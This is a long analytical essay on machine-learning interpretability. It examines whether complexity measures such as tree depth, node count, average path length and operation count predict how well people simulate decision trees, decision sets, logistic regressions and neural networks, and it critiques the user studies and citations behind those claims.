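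"Depth four" means different things in different studies. Tambwekar and colleagues took their trees from a collection in which crowdworkers filled in "a binary tree of depth four consisting of fifteen empty text-fields". Fifteen nodes make four levels, but there are only three tests between the top and the lowest leaves. If depth is the number of tests, as it is in the animal survey, those trees have a depth of at most three. By that definition, a tree of depth four could have 31 nodes, about twice as many as the crowdworkers could fill in, so citing the car study as evidence for such trees could be a mistake.

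The diagram and the training also help people, and a new paper may not provide either. Before each task in the animal survey, respondents read instructions and had to answer a trial question correctly. They then saw every tree in the style of the data-mining program Orange, with colours and pie charts. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare that style with plain text, on a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference for the diagram was 2.31. By then respondents were used to the Orange style, which Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them towards it. On the same scale, the average preference was 1.92 for trees with four leaves over trees with ten, and 1.54 for meaningful attribute and class names over meaningless ones. The wording of the questions also made a difference. Checking a negated statement slowed people down, and it reduced their accuracy more than a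 deeper or larger tree did.

Students took part in most of the early experiments. *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Dumas and Frénay, 2019) partly defends this, because students who have taken the same courses differ less from one another and the experimenter knows what they have learned. Piltaver and colleagues are more worried, because their experts did much better than their students on two of the four tasks. Both points seem fair. A uniform group makes it easier to detect a difference between two trees, but students' absolute scores are weak evidence of how well loan officers would do.

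The evidence that "people understand decision trees" is good if this means that people with some training in computing can find a small tree's output for a given case. It is weaker if it means that they can say what the whole tree does, and weaker still for people with no technical background. The imagined researchers with the 85% loan tree could reasonably cite the animal survey to argue that a data analyst would trace their tree correctly. But all but one of the attributes in the animal data are yes-or-no facts, while a loan tree compares amounts of money with thresholds. Piltaver and colleagues name bank loans among the subjects on which their results still need confirming.

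### The citations behind the claim

Researchers who call trees interpretable usually cite something. Piltaver and colleagues do so themselves, when their introduction says that people consider trees and rules the most comprehensible kinds of model. They cite four earlier works for this, including a 2014 review by Freitas and Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*. A little later, when explaining why they ran a survey, they say that Freitas used expert judgement and that Martens and colleagues measured the complexity of models. (This sorting is rough, since it also counts Allahyari and Lavesson among those who only measured complexity, although they surveyed 50 students.)

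The abstract of the paper by Martens and colleagues fits that description. They propose a framework for judging models by accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability (roughly, whether a model agrees with what experts already know about the subject). They also say they review existing measures and introduce a new metric for justifiability, which they apply to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave. The abstract doesn't mention participants. Lage and colleagues describe Freitas's review as covering many works that define interpretability by model size and as arguing that researchers should consider other measures too. Both works may help researchers decide what to measure, but citing them doesn't provide the experiment that premise 1 needs.

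Later papers sometimes claim more than the cited work found, even when that work did involve people. Piltaver and colleagues say they study trees because trees are more comprehensible than rules, and cite Allahyari and Lavesson, whose evidence was 50 students' opinions of models from six algorithms. Lage and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated that decision sets are more interpretable than other logic-based models. They cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, which they describe as comparing decision sets only with rule lists, on a task of describing boundaries.

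Piltaver and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson's study as finding that more complex models were less understandable, while Lage and colleagues list it among studies that found larger models can be more interpretable. Complexity and understandability were negatively correlated for at least one of the study's two data sets, so both groups may be reporting part of a mixed result.

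## Which measures of complexity track human performance

Researchers who claim, without testing anyone, that their decision tree is easier to follow than an older one have to decide what makes a tree simple. They usually pick one of three measures. Depth is the largest number of tests that any case can meet. Node count is the number of tests and answers in the whole tree. Average path length is the mean number of tests per case over some set of data. If a fraction $p_\ell$ of the cases end at leaf $\ell$, after $d_\ell$ tests, then

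$$\text{depth} = \max_\ell\, d_\ell \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{average path length} = \sum_\ell p_\ell\, d_\ell$$

Some researchers count leaves instead of nodes. When every test has two answers, a tree has one more leaf than tests, so both counts rank trees in the same order.

### Two trees that the measures rank differently

Suppose a bank is choosing between two decision trees. Tree A is balanced and has seven tests, and every applicant goes through three of them. Tree B is a chain of five tests, each of which either decides the application or passes it on to the next one. The first test decides 80% of applications, and 4% end at each of the other five leaves. Tree B's average path length is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.04 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5) = 1.56.

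| Measure | Tree A | Tree B | Simpler tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 | 5 | A |
| Number of tests | 7 | 5 | B |
| Node count, with leaves | 15 | 11 | B |
| Average path length | 3 | 1.56 | B |

A paper that reported only depth would rate tree A as more interpretable, while one that reported average path length or node count instead would favor tree B. Both could be right, since the measures suit different readers. A clerk who traces hundreds of applications would care about average path length, while an auditor who has to read the whole policy would care about node count. Depth matters if there is a limit on how long any single case may take.

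Average path length also depends on who applies. If the first test settled only 20% of applications and 16% ended at each of the other leaves, tree B's average would rise to 3.24 and tree A would be simpler, though neither tree had changed. A bank's tree could therefore become harder to use when the bank lends to a new group of customers.

In the animal survey, people took longer when the answer lay deeper in the tree, so path length is at least somewhat related to effort. But in their technical report on decision sets, Lage and colleagues thought it unclear whether researchers should prioritize fewer nodes or shorter average paths.

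### Lines, chunks and repeated terms

Probably the best evidence on which kinds of complexity slow people down comes from experiments that Lage and colleagues ran on decision sets. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, and varied three things:

- size: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output of each line
- cognitive chunks: 1, 3 or 5
- repetition: the conditions that describe the case appear 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the decision set

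In these experiments, a cognitive chunk is a combination of conditions that can appear in several lines of the rules. For example, a bank's rules might use "income above 40,000 and debt under 10,000" more than once. The chunk is implicit if each line that uses it spells it out, and explicit if the rules first define it as, say, "solvent" and then use that name.

Each kind of complexity had one experiment about meals for aliens and another about medicines for them, with the same logic and different words. At every level, participants answered a simulation, a verification and a counterfactual question. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second. Lage and colleagues timed only the correct answers, and their regressions give the extra seconds for each unit of complexity:

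| What increased | Range | Seconds per unit, medicines | Seconds per unit, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 to 10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Terms in each output | 2 to 5 | 2.35 | 1.57 |
| Cognitive chunks | 1 to 5 | 6.04 | 5.88 |
| Repetitions | 2 to 5 | 1.90 | 0.88 |

Over the ranges tested, new chunks increased response time by up to about 20 seconds, length by up to about 10, and repetition by a few seconds at most. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant in either domain. This weakens the case for penalising overlap between rules, as researchers who fit decision sets have often done, because Lage and colleagues regard that as equivalent to penalising repetition. They suggest paying more attention to length and new concepts.

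The comparison between chunks and lines is not entirely direct, because participants needed every chunk to get the right answer but could scan past most of the lines in a long decision set. Extra chunks are a little like extra tests on an applicant's path through a tree, while extra lines are more like branches the applicant never reaches. If this analogy holds, it suggests that path length is a better measure than node count of the effort needed to compute one output. But a chunk is also more complicated than a single test, which could explain much of the difference.

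None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think that asking people to prioritize accuracy made any effect show up in response times instead. The choice of participants may also have contributed. Only 367 of the 900 remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, and people who struggle with a short decision set might well make more mistakes on a long one. Among those who remained, complexity tracked response time but not accuracy, so the study supports the claim that a shorter decision set saves effort, but not that it prevents mistakes.

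Participants also rated how hard each question was, and the ratings largely followed the response times. Lage and colleagues suggest that ratings could therefore sometimes replace timing. But they note that everyone received the same $3, so people who finished faster earned more per hour and may have disliked slow questions for that reason.

### An error about the two domains

Lage and colleagues' text and results table conflict about the experiment in which size affected response time. According to the text, the number of lines and of output terms had a significant effect only in the meal experiment. But the table's p-values are smaller for medicine (about 0.00001 for lines and 0.00007 for output terms) than for meals (0.003 and 0.04). They applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The table contains 66 tests, so the threshold is about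 0.0008 and only the medicine results pass.

The table appears to be correct. An earlier workshop paper by Lage and colleagues covers only the meal experiments, and its figures match the table's meal column. The text swaps the domains elsewhere, for instance in reporting that people rated implicit chunks as easier only in the meal experiment. The error makes little practical difference, since an extra line added about a second in both domains, but anyone who cites the significant effect of size should cite it for medicines.

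### Why naming a concept slowed people down

People were faster when the decision set spelled out each chunk (a combination of conditions) than when it defined a name for it, by about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for meals. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. Psychologists have long argued that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, but that one item can stand for several others, as when someone remembers the letters CIAFBINSA as CIA, FBI and NSA. Naming a chunk should help in the same way.

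One explanation is that people had to look at both the definition and the line that used the name. Each name also appeared only twice after its definition, so participants had little chance to benefit from learning it. Loan officers who already know what "solvent" means might do better with the name, and Lage and colleagues call for further experiments on familiar concepts and on concepts that recur more often. Until someone runs them, penalizing the amount of text is risky, because an algorithm could shorten a decision set by naming every recurring combination, and the shorter version might take longer to use.

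### How far the ranking holds

The type of question mattered about as much as the complexity of the decision set. In the size experiments, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, a larger difference than eight extra lines made, and people got them wrong more often. Simulation was the fastest task even though participants had to assemble a recommendation themselves, perhaps because any combination from the correct categories was accepted. Since complexity had similar effects across tasks, Lage and colleagues propose that future studies save money by using only simulation. That seems reasonable for finding which of two decision sets is easier, but it would overestimate how well people answer counterfactual questions.

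The ranking of chunks above length is less certain. In an earlier round of these experiments, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* that extra lines increased response time the most. In both rounds, people responded more slowly with named chunks than with unnamed ones, repetition had a smaller effect, and accuracy changed little.

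There were also far fewer decision sets than participants. Lage and colleagues wrote one by hand for each combination of levels: six for size, six for chunks and four for repetition. If the ten-line set with five output terms were unusually confusing, that would appear in the regression as an effect of size. Both domains used the same logic, so the agreement between them shows mainly that the choice of words made little difference. And because no learning algorithm produced the 16 sets, the experiments can't show whether ten lines from one algorithm are as easy to use as ten lines from another, which someone proposing a new algorithm would need to know.

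### Training a network to have short paths

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, had already built a measure of tree complexity into the training of neural networks. They chose average path length because it counts the yes-or-no calculations a person would need for an average prediction. They considered node count, but worried that it would penalise accurate trees, such as Tree B, that are quick for most cases and complicated for a few outliers.

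A neural network has no paths of its own, so Wu and colleagues use those of a tree that imitates it:

1. Run the network, with its current weights $W$, on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no outputs.
2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those outputs, and prune the branches it can do without.
3. Count the tests that each input meets in the tree. The average is the penalty $\Omega(W)$.
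4. Adjust the weights to reduce the network's prediction error plus $\lambda\,\Omega(W)$, where a larger $\lambda$ gives more importance to short paths.

The usual way to train a network is hard to apply to the last step. It calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the total, then moves all the weights in the direction that reduces it. But a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the fitted tree exactly as it was, and occasionally changes it abruptly, so there is no slope to follow.

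Wu and colleagues get around this by training a second, smaller network that takes all the weights of the main network as its input and estimates the path length. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it does have a slope. If $\hat{\Omega}(W, \xi)$ is the estimate and $\xi$ the second network's own weights, they choose $\xi$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j, \xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\, \lVert \xi \rVert^2$$

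The last term keeps $\xi$ small. Each $W_j$ is a set of weights for which Wu and colleagues have fitted a tree and measured the true path length. Most of these examples come from the training run, so there are few at the start, and they add randomly chosen weights to make up for this. Later they drop the oldest examples, because the main network's weights have changed since then. On a speech-recognition task, training took less than twice as long as with a standard penalty on the weights.

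Wu and colleagues' method finds accurate networks that decision trees with short paths can imitate. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On an artificial task, their networks reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks with standard penalties needed more than 25. On data from intensive-care patients with sepsis, the gain in AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 for path lengths from 2 to 10.

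Wu and colleagues conclude from path lengths and clinicians' opinions that their networks are easier for people to simulate. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that one tree used measures of breathing to predict the need for a ventilator. He was more puzzled by a tree that predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. This is a good use of a readable tree, but it doesn't show whether he could work out the tree's outputs or whether a longer path would have made this harder.

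The earlier survey also covered only short paths, with no animal requiring more than seven tests. Wu and colleagues, however, describe trees with an average path length of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. People may be able to trace 25 tests with enough patience, but those user studies give no evidence that they can.

A tree can have a short average path and still have many nodes, although Wu and colleagues write as if short average paths meant few nodes. Adding five tests to the end of Tree B's chain would double the number of tests but raise the average path length from 1.56 to 1.76 at most, because only the last 4% of applicants would reach them. A network trained with this penalty could therefore end up with an imitating tree that is quick to trace in nearly every case but very long to read in full. The imitating trees also disagreed with their networks on 7% to 19% of test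 cases, depending on the task.

Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, extend the method to networks that no single small tree can imitate well. They divide the inputs beforehand into regions that people can interpret, and train the network to behave more like a small tree in each region. A doctor checking one patient needs only the tree for that patient's region, but a regulator who wants to understand the whole network has to read every tree. Average path length doesn't measure that extra work.

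### Timing people during the search

Another approach is to measure people's performance during the search for a model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, trained hundreds of decision trees on each of several data sets and kept those above an accuracy threshold. The threshold was 95% for mushroom data, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and 80% for census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

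People then predicted the outputs of one tree for eight inputs, and their average response time became the tree's score. After each round, a statistical model estimated how long people would take with the trees they had not seen yet, on the assumption that trees which rely on similar features take similar times. The next tree to test was

$$M_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{M}\ \big[\mu(M) - \kappa\,\sigma(M)\big]$$

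where $\mu(M)$ is the estimated response time, $\sigma(M)$ is the uncertainty of the estimate and $\kappa$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The search therefore tries trees that look quick, but also trees about which it has little information. This keeps down the number of user studies, and each run with people lasted only ten rounds.

Before involving human participants, Lage, Ross and colleagues checked how much the choice of computed measure matters. They compared average path length, node count, the number of features in the whole tree and the average number of different features on a path. (A path that tests income three times has only one feature.) The best tree by one measure sometimes ranked very badly by another. They also found that calculating the right measure on a small sample of inputs can pick better trees than calculating the wrong one on all of them.

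That is a reasonable argument for a small user study over a precise proxy, but it probably overstates the study's advantages. Unlike a computed measure, people don't always give the same answer for the same input. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, response times varied so much that the search wasn't worth its cost, so Lage, Ross and colleagues recruited machine-learning researchers instead.

With these participants, response times fell as the search went on. Practice explains little of the fall, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. Lage, Ross and colleagues suggest that different measures matter to people on different data sets.

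If they are right, nobody can validate node count once and then use it everywhere, even for decision trees. But the evidence is thin. A NIPS reviewer of *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) pointed out that none of the trees chosen with people's help seemed to beat the best trees chosen by a computed measure. The reviewer also thought the response times varied too much for firm conclusions and requested a test of statistical significance. Finally, the reviewer asked whether the score, whose formula contains only time, took account of wrong answers, since a tree that people simulate quickly but incorrectly should count as hard to interpret.

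The display may also have played a part. Participants saw only the facts about each case that the tree used, so a tree with fewer features also gave them a shorter list to search. The number of features in the tree might matter less if the screen showed every fact about a person.

After reading the response to the reviews, the reviewer accepted the results as some evidence for the computed measures, but suggested testing them more directly by giving people trees that differ on each measure and seeing how well they do. Trees like A and B would suit this test because the measures rank their complexity differently.

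### Experts who want a longer tree

Lage, Ross and colleagues also mention doctors who preferred longer trees to shorter ones. The case comes from *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrač, 1999), which takes it from a report by the computer scientist Ivan Bratko. A specialist found many decision trees for the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases unnatural, although their measured accuracy was well above that of medical experts. The specialist commented that the trees "didn't tell enough". The researchers explained that they had pruned the trees to make them more accurate, and encouraged the specialist to put branches back. The specialist preferred the larger trees even though they were less accurate.

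Lavrač says that physicians frequently dislike heavily pruned trees because the trees use too few facts about the patient. Those she worked with also disliked short rules. They preferred a method that adds up the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every available fact, which seemed to them closer to how they diagnose patients.

These are opinions, and nobody timed the doctors or checked whether they could predict a tree's output. The specialist might well have traced the pruned trees faster, so the case doesn't show that node count is a bad measure of simulatability. But it is evidence against using node count to measure interpretability in general, because the specialist wanted a tree that gave an adequate account of the patient, and the pruned trees were too small to do that.

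### Leaf count in a 2026 pruning study

Researchers still use simple counts. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) uses the number of leaves in a decision tree as a proxy for interpretability. Ringer and Tokic train trees to imitate neural networks that control simulated machines, then remove parts of the trees. For a simulated lunar lander, the full tree has 1,024 leaves and earns about 90% of the original network's reward. A pruned tree with 32 leaves earns 78%, though the rewards vary a lot between attempts.

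The authors say that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural networks in this role, but they cite a position paper by Freitas and a conceptual analysis by Lipton.

The choice of measure matters for their main pruning method, which removes the nodes that the machine visits least, as long as the reward stays high enough. This reduces the number of leaves efficiently, but rarely visited nodes hardly affect average path length. Removing the last test from tree B, which only 8% of applicants reach, would cut the leaves from six to five but shorten the average path only from 1.56 tests to 1.48, a difference that a clerk tracing applications would barely notice.

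Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that leaf count may not be sufficient, since a larger tree with clearly understandable attributes could be more readable than a smaller one. They call for user studies to find out which measures correlate with human understanding.

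## Whether a measure validated on trees holds for other model families

The evidence that people can follow models, and that more complex models take more effort to follow, comes mostly from trees and rules. Researchers also call linear models interpretable because they have few weights, or claim that a tree is easier to follow than a neural network because it takes fewer steps. Those claims depend on premise 3, that the relation between the measure and people's performance holds in the new family. Testing this premise requires giving people models from several families, as Slack and colleagues did with their worksheets.

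### Trees, logistic regressions and networks

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Each participant got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network in random order, and answered two questions about each. The first tested forward simulation. The second changed one input slightly and asked for the new output, which is the easier form of counterfactual simulation. All outputs were "yes" or "no". The analysis covers the 930 participants who solved a simple addition problem correctly and said at the end that they had made a full effort.

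Slack and colleagues invented four data sets with two, three or five numerical inputs, named only by letters so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. All three kinds of model could classify the test cases perfectly. The researchers had planned a data set with ten inputs, but they limited the largest to five after pilot participants took too long.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
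|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would get half of the answers right on each question, so these scores overstate how many participants worked out the answer. If everyone who failed to work out the first output flipped a coin, about 54% of participants worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. Even the result for trees is far below the 97.6% in the animal survey. Participants in that survey had a computing background and looked up yes-or-no facts in small trees, whereas these participants were lay people who compared numbers such as −80 with thresholds in trees with no depth limit.

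Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regressions are "locally interpretable", meaning that people can do both tasks, and that neural networks are not. Their test for each task is whether people beat a coin, which is a low bar. Logistic regression passes it although fewer than half of the participants got both answers right. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and networks was too small to count as evidence once the researchers corrected for the 28 tests they had considered. After the same correction, 54% on the changed input is indistinguishable from guessing. (Without it, the p-value would be about 0.03, so a few people probably did understand what the change would do.)

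Mistakes on the original input may partly explain the low network scores on the changed input, but they can't be the main reason. When answering about the changed input, participants saw the calculations they had already filled in but got no blanks for new ones, so an early mistake could spoil both answers. Yet in the table, of the 556 people who were right about the network's first output, 337 (61%) were also right about the second, compared with 83% for trees. This is a rough check, and some of the 556 had presumably guessed.

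Slack and colleagues print an example in which one input changes from −85 to −89. The three totals in the second layer are originally −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, and the rule "keep the bigger of 0 and the total" turns them all into zero. The change leaves the first total the same and lowers the other two, so all three still become zero and the output stays "no". Someone who understands the network can see this without redoing the arithmetic. People lacked that understanding, and the worksheet teaches them only how to carry out the steps.

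### What counts as an operation

Slack and colleagues compared the families by operation count, the number of elementary steps a model executes to produce one output. They ran the models in Python and counted the arithmetic operations and true-or-false checks as they happened. Before the study, they registered predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose.

For a tree, the count follows from the length of the path. At each test, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes the comparison. Looking up a value counts as arithmetic, and the other two steps are true-or-false checks. When the program arrives at a leaf, it presumably does one more lookup and one more leaf check. A path with $d$ tests therefore takes

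$$\underbrace{(d+1)}_{\text{arithmetic}} + \underbrace{(2d+1)}_{\text{true or false}} = 3d+2$$

operations. This agrees with both of the paths that Slack and colleagues count: 17 operations at depth five (6 arithmetic and 11 true-or-false) and 32 at depth ten (11 and 21).

Among trees, the operation count ranks inputs exactly as path length does, so there is no reason to prefer one to the other. The count is useful only because it also applies to models that have no paths. But about two thirds of a tree's operations are steps a person hardly notices, such as checking whether a branch has ended, which anyone looking at a diagram can see.

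If only the comparisons counted, a path with ten tests would score 10 instead of 32. A logistic regression that scored 20 would then rate as harder than the path, whereas under the original rule it would rate as easier. Both rules rank tree paths in the same order, so no study of trees could show which rule is right.

### Why family and count are confounded

Participants took longer as the operation count rose, most clearly on the original input. Some spent more than half an hour simulating a network. Slack and colleagues suspect that they kept going for fear of losing their pay, and that people with less time would be unable to simulate a network at all.

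Accuracy fell clearly as the operation count rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks. The abstract of Slack and colleagues' paper reports the fall without mentioning that it was clear only for trees. The result for trees is still useful, because greater complexity mainly slowed people down in the animal survey and in Lage and colleagues' experiments. Slack and colleagues may have been able to detect the extra mistakes because their trees were deeper and their participants less expert.

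The missing trend in the other two families is weak evidence against the measure, because the experiment was unlikely to detect one. Different inputs take paths of different lengths through a tree, so even a single tree provides a range of counts, whereas a logistic regression or a neural network performs the same calculations on every input. Each of these two families had only four trained models, and two of the four had two inputs and so probably the same count, leaving three different counts per family. The data set also changed along with the count, so even a clear trend would have been hard to attribute to the count alone.

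The ranges for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap either, and the worksheets show why. Suppose every multiplication, addition, comparison and similar step counts as one. A logistic regression with $n$ inputs then takes $2n+5$ steps, and a network takes $6n+35$. (Slack and colleagues describe one hidden layer of three nodes, but the printed worksheet has two, and the formula follows the worksheet.)

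| Inputs | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 47 |
| 3 | 11 | 53 |
| 5 | 15 | 65 |

These counts differ from those Slack and colleagues took from the running program, but both have the same gap. The largest logistic regression takes less than a third as many steps as the smallest network.

Two explanations therefore fit the lower scores on networks. Perhaps people risk making a mistake at each step in any model family, and networks have more steps. Or perhaps people find even small networks hard because the intermediate totals don't stand for anything they recognise. A measure validated on trees could carry over to networks under the first explanation but not the second. If the second is right, people would find a network harder to follow than a tree with the same operation count.

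This is the Prentice criterion again, with the family in place of the treatment:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{count}, \text{family}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{count})$$

Checking this equivalence requires models from different families with the same operation count. Slack and colleagues found that people consistently failed on the largest networks, and suggest that people may struggle with any model above 100 operations. But no other kind of model in the study was that large, partly because models of that size would have been too big to display, so they leave it to further work to determine whether size or family caused the failures.

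Matching operation counts across model families looks feasible. By the formula for trees, 101 operations correspond to a path of 33 tests. A full tree of that depth would have about 17 billion nodes, but a chain of tests like tree B needs only 67. At the low end, the two-node loan network can be run in seven steps (four subtractions and three comparisons), fewer than the nine on the smallest logistic regression worksheet. If people still did worse on the network than on the regression, the likely reason would be its model family.

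A new experiment would also have to change the display. People saw trees as diagrams but worked through the other two models on worksheets, so part of the trees' advantage may come from the diagram. Slack and colleagues suggest that the similar worksheets may also explain why logistic regressions and networks had such close results on the original input. The choice of data matters too, because the same model families could have had quite different counts on other data. In three of the four data sets, the researchers had rotated the points around an axis. A logistic regression can follow a sloping boundary with a single weighted sum, but a tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate it with a series of tests.

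### Timing programs instead of people

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared model families on a much larger scale, without participants. They trained simpler models to imitate existing neural networks that performed well at controlling simulated robots and video game characters. The resulting policies, about 40,000 in all, are linear models, decision trees, small neural networks and oblique trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold.

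They then score each policy by the time a computer takes to choose one action and by the policy's size in bytes. The time is meant to represent the effort of working out one output, and the size is meant to represent the effort of reading the whole model.

Neither score means much if the software differs between families. A program that processes whole lists of numbers at once will look simpler than one that goes through them one by one, but only because it is better engineered. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one step after another, which they call "unfolding". In a task where a small car has to get up a hill, the linear policy becomes three lines that each multiply the car's position and speed by two weights and add a constant, followed by two comparisons to find the largest result. Before unfolding, policies from the same family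 got nearly the same score even when one had many more parameters than another, but after unfolding their scores differed.

On simple control tasks, trees run faster than neural networks, but networks can be smaller than trees when both have similar numbers of parameters. Kohler and colleagues connect this to Lipton's remark that a compact network may be easier to follow than a deep tree. A tree of depth ten can contain 1,023 tests, but each input goes through only ten of them. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 nodes and four outputs is shorter to write down, with 484 weights and constants, but it takes far longer to run because it uses all of them for every input.

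Separating the two scores is the most useful part of this work because it prevents researchers from ranking model families without saying what the reader wants to do. It also exposes a mistake that Kohler and colleagues find in earlier papers, which count every node in a tree even though a reader passes through only some of them to reach an output.

But the size score only partly captures Lipton's point. A person who has read all 484 numbers may still have no idea what the network does, while many of the 1,023 tests may make sense on their own. Replacing "s[0]" with "position" adds bytes and so worsens a program's size score, yet respondents in the animal survey clearly preferred trees with meaningful names.

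The time score has a different weakness. A computer takes roughly as long to multiply −30.83 by a car's speed as to check whether the speed is above zero, but a person without a calculator takes longer to multiply. Treating the two steps as about equally hard affects the paper's conclusions about model families. For a simulated lunar lander, Kohler and colleagues find that a neural network gives the best combination of performance and interpretability by either score. If the arithmetic is much harder for people than for a computer, a tree that performs slightly worse might be the better choice for them.

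### Validation without new participants

Kohler and colleagues validate their method by comparing its results with earlier work. They cite Lavrač for the claim that trees of different sizes differ in interpretability. They cite three other papers as user studies in which trees were easier to understand than equations, although the abstract of the one by Martens and colleagues mentions no participants. They also cite Lipton for the possibility that a network is easier to understand than a tree.

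These comparisons would be hard to fail. If trees do better on time, the result agrees with the papers that favour trees, and if networks do better on size, it agrees with Lipton. The comparison with Lavrač requires only that scores vary with size, so it would also have succeeded if large trees had scored better than small ones, and the specialist in Lavrač's example did prefer large trees.

Kohler and colleagues also compared the time and size scores with results from formal verification, in which software proves that a policy will never do something, such as firing a lander's engine towards the ground at low altitude. Networks with worse scores took longer to verify. They ran this check only on neural networks, because trees require different software and the times would not be comparable, so it provides no evidence about comparisons between families. The time a computer needs to find a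 proof is also little evidence of whether a person can work out one action.

Some researchers argue for such a measure from theory. As Kohler and colleagues describe it, Barceló and colleagues (2020) propose measuring interpretability by the computation needed to verify a model's properties, since that computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a network. Someone could also assign "decision complexity" scores by argument, for example one point for a comparison and three for a multiplication. This would at least make the relative weights of the operations explicit, whereas with inference time they depend on the processor. But if a critic thought a multiplication deserved ten points, only an experiment with people could settle the disagreement.

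### Two human studies with one tree

Two later papers cite Kohler and colleagues for a human "policy interpretability protocol", in which participants work out by hand which action a policy would take. Kohler and colleagues' own experiments involve no participants, and neither later paper supplies the missing evidence, because neither compares people's performance across model families.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, train decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to imitate neural networks that play two Atari games. In their human study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and predicted the tree's action in four trials. Qian and Zhao recorded accuracy, response time and trust, but give no figures for these in the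 main text. They left the regressions out of the study to keep it simple, and chose the tree partly because it had "the clearest if–then style rules". They therefore assumed that trees are easier to understand than regressions, without comparing the two.

They had everything they needed for that comparison. In one worked example, the tree reaches an action after three tests, such as whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. In another, the linear model multiplies five numbers by weights such as 0.000277, adds the results to 7.37 and rounds down. Both models choose an action in the same game from the same 16 features. Giving half of the participants the linear model would have shown how much harder the arithmetic is, at least for people who know the field. (The features come from a neural network that processes the screen, and Qian and Zhao admit that they have no clear meaning. Participants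 could follow the numbers but not learn anything about ghosts or pellets from them.)

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, increase the number of participants to 50 but again use only Ms. Pac-Man and a single tree. It is also unclear which tree participants saw. The paper says the four questions are based on the tree it prints, which starts with a test of feature 13. Yet the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could get past the first test. The worked example in Qian and Zhao's SILVER paper uses those three features, and the values are of the right size for its thresholds. The second question, for instance, leads through that example's three tests to action 7. The answers therefore probably concern the SILVER tree and shouldn't count as evidence about the printed one.

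Even without this confusion, either study could show at most that people can follow a few numerical comparisons. That would support premise 1 for small trees. Using it as evidence about a linear policy, or for Kohler and colleagues' ranking of model families, would again require premise 3.

### When a tree's tests are not simple comparisons

A measure can fail to carry over even between models that researchers place in the same family. In an oblique tree with eight inputs, each test takes eight multiplications, seven additions and a comparison, so a path with three tests takes 48 steps, compared with three in an ordinary tree. Average path length would be the same for both trees. Kohler and colleagues sensibly treat oblique trees as a separate class, but readers of a paper that reported only depth would not see the difference.

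Prototype trees, which classify images, are harder to simulate. Each node contains a prototype, a small patch of a training image, such as part of a bird's wing. The model finds the most similar patch in the new image and follows one branch if the match is close enough and the other if it isn't. Even if the path is short and the diagram is easy to read, a person can't calculate the similarity by looking, because the model computes it from the internal features of a neural network. They have to judge by eye whether the two patches look alike, and their judgment may differ from the model's result.

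Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested such judgements in *HIVE*, human studies with nearly 1,000 participants that covered prototype trees and three other ways of explaining image classifiers. People rated how similar the prototypes were to the image regions that the models had matched with them, and their ratings often differed from the models' own. When someone simulates a prototype tree, one such disagreement can send them down the wrong branch. People can follow a path of five tests through a loan tree with almost no effort, but if they agreed with a prototype tree at 80% of nodes, independently each time, they would follow a path of that length correctly only about a third of the time.

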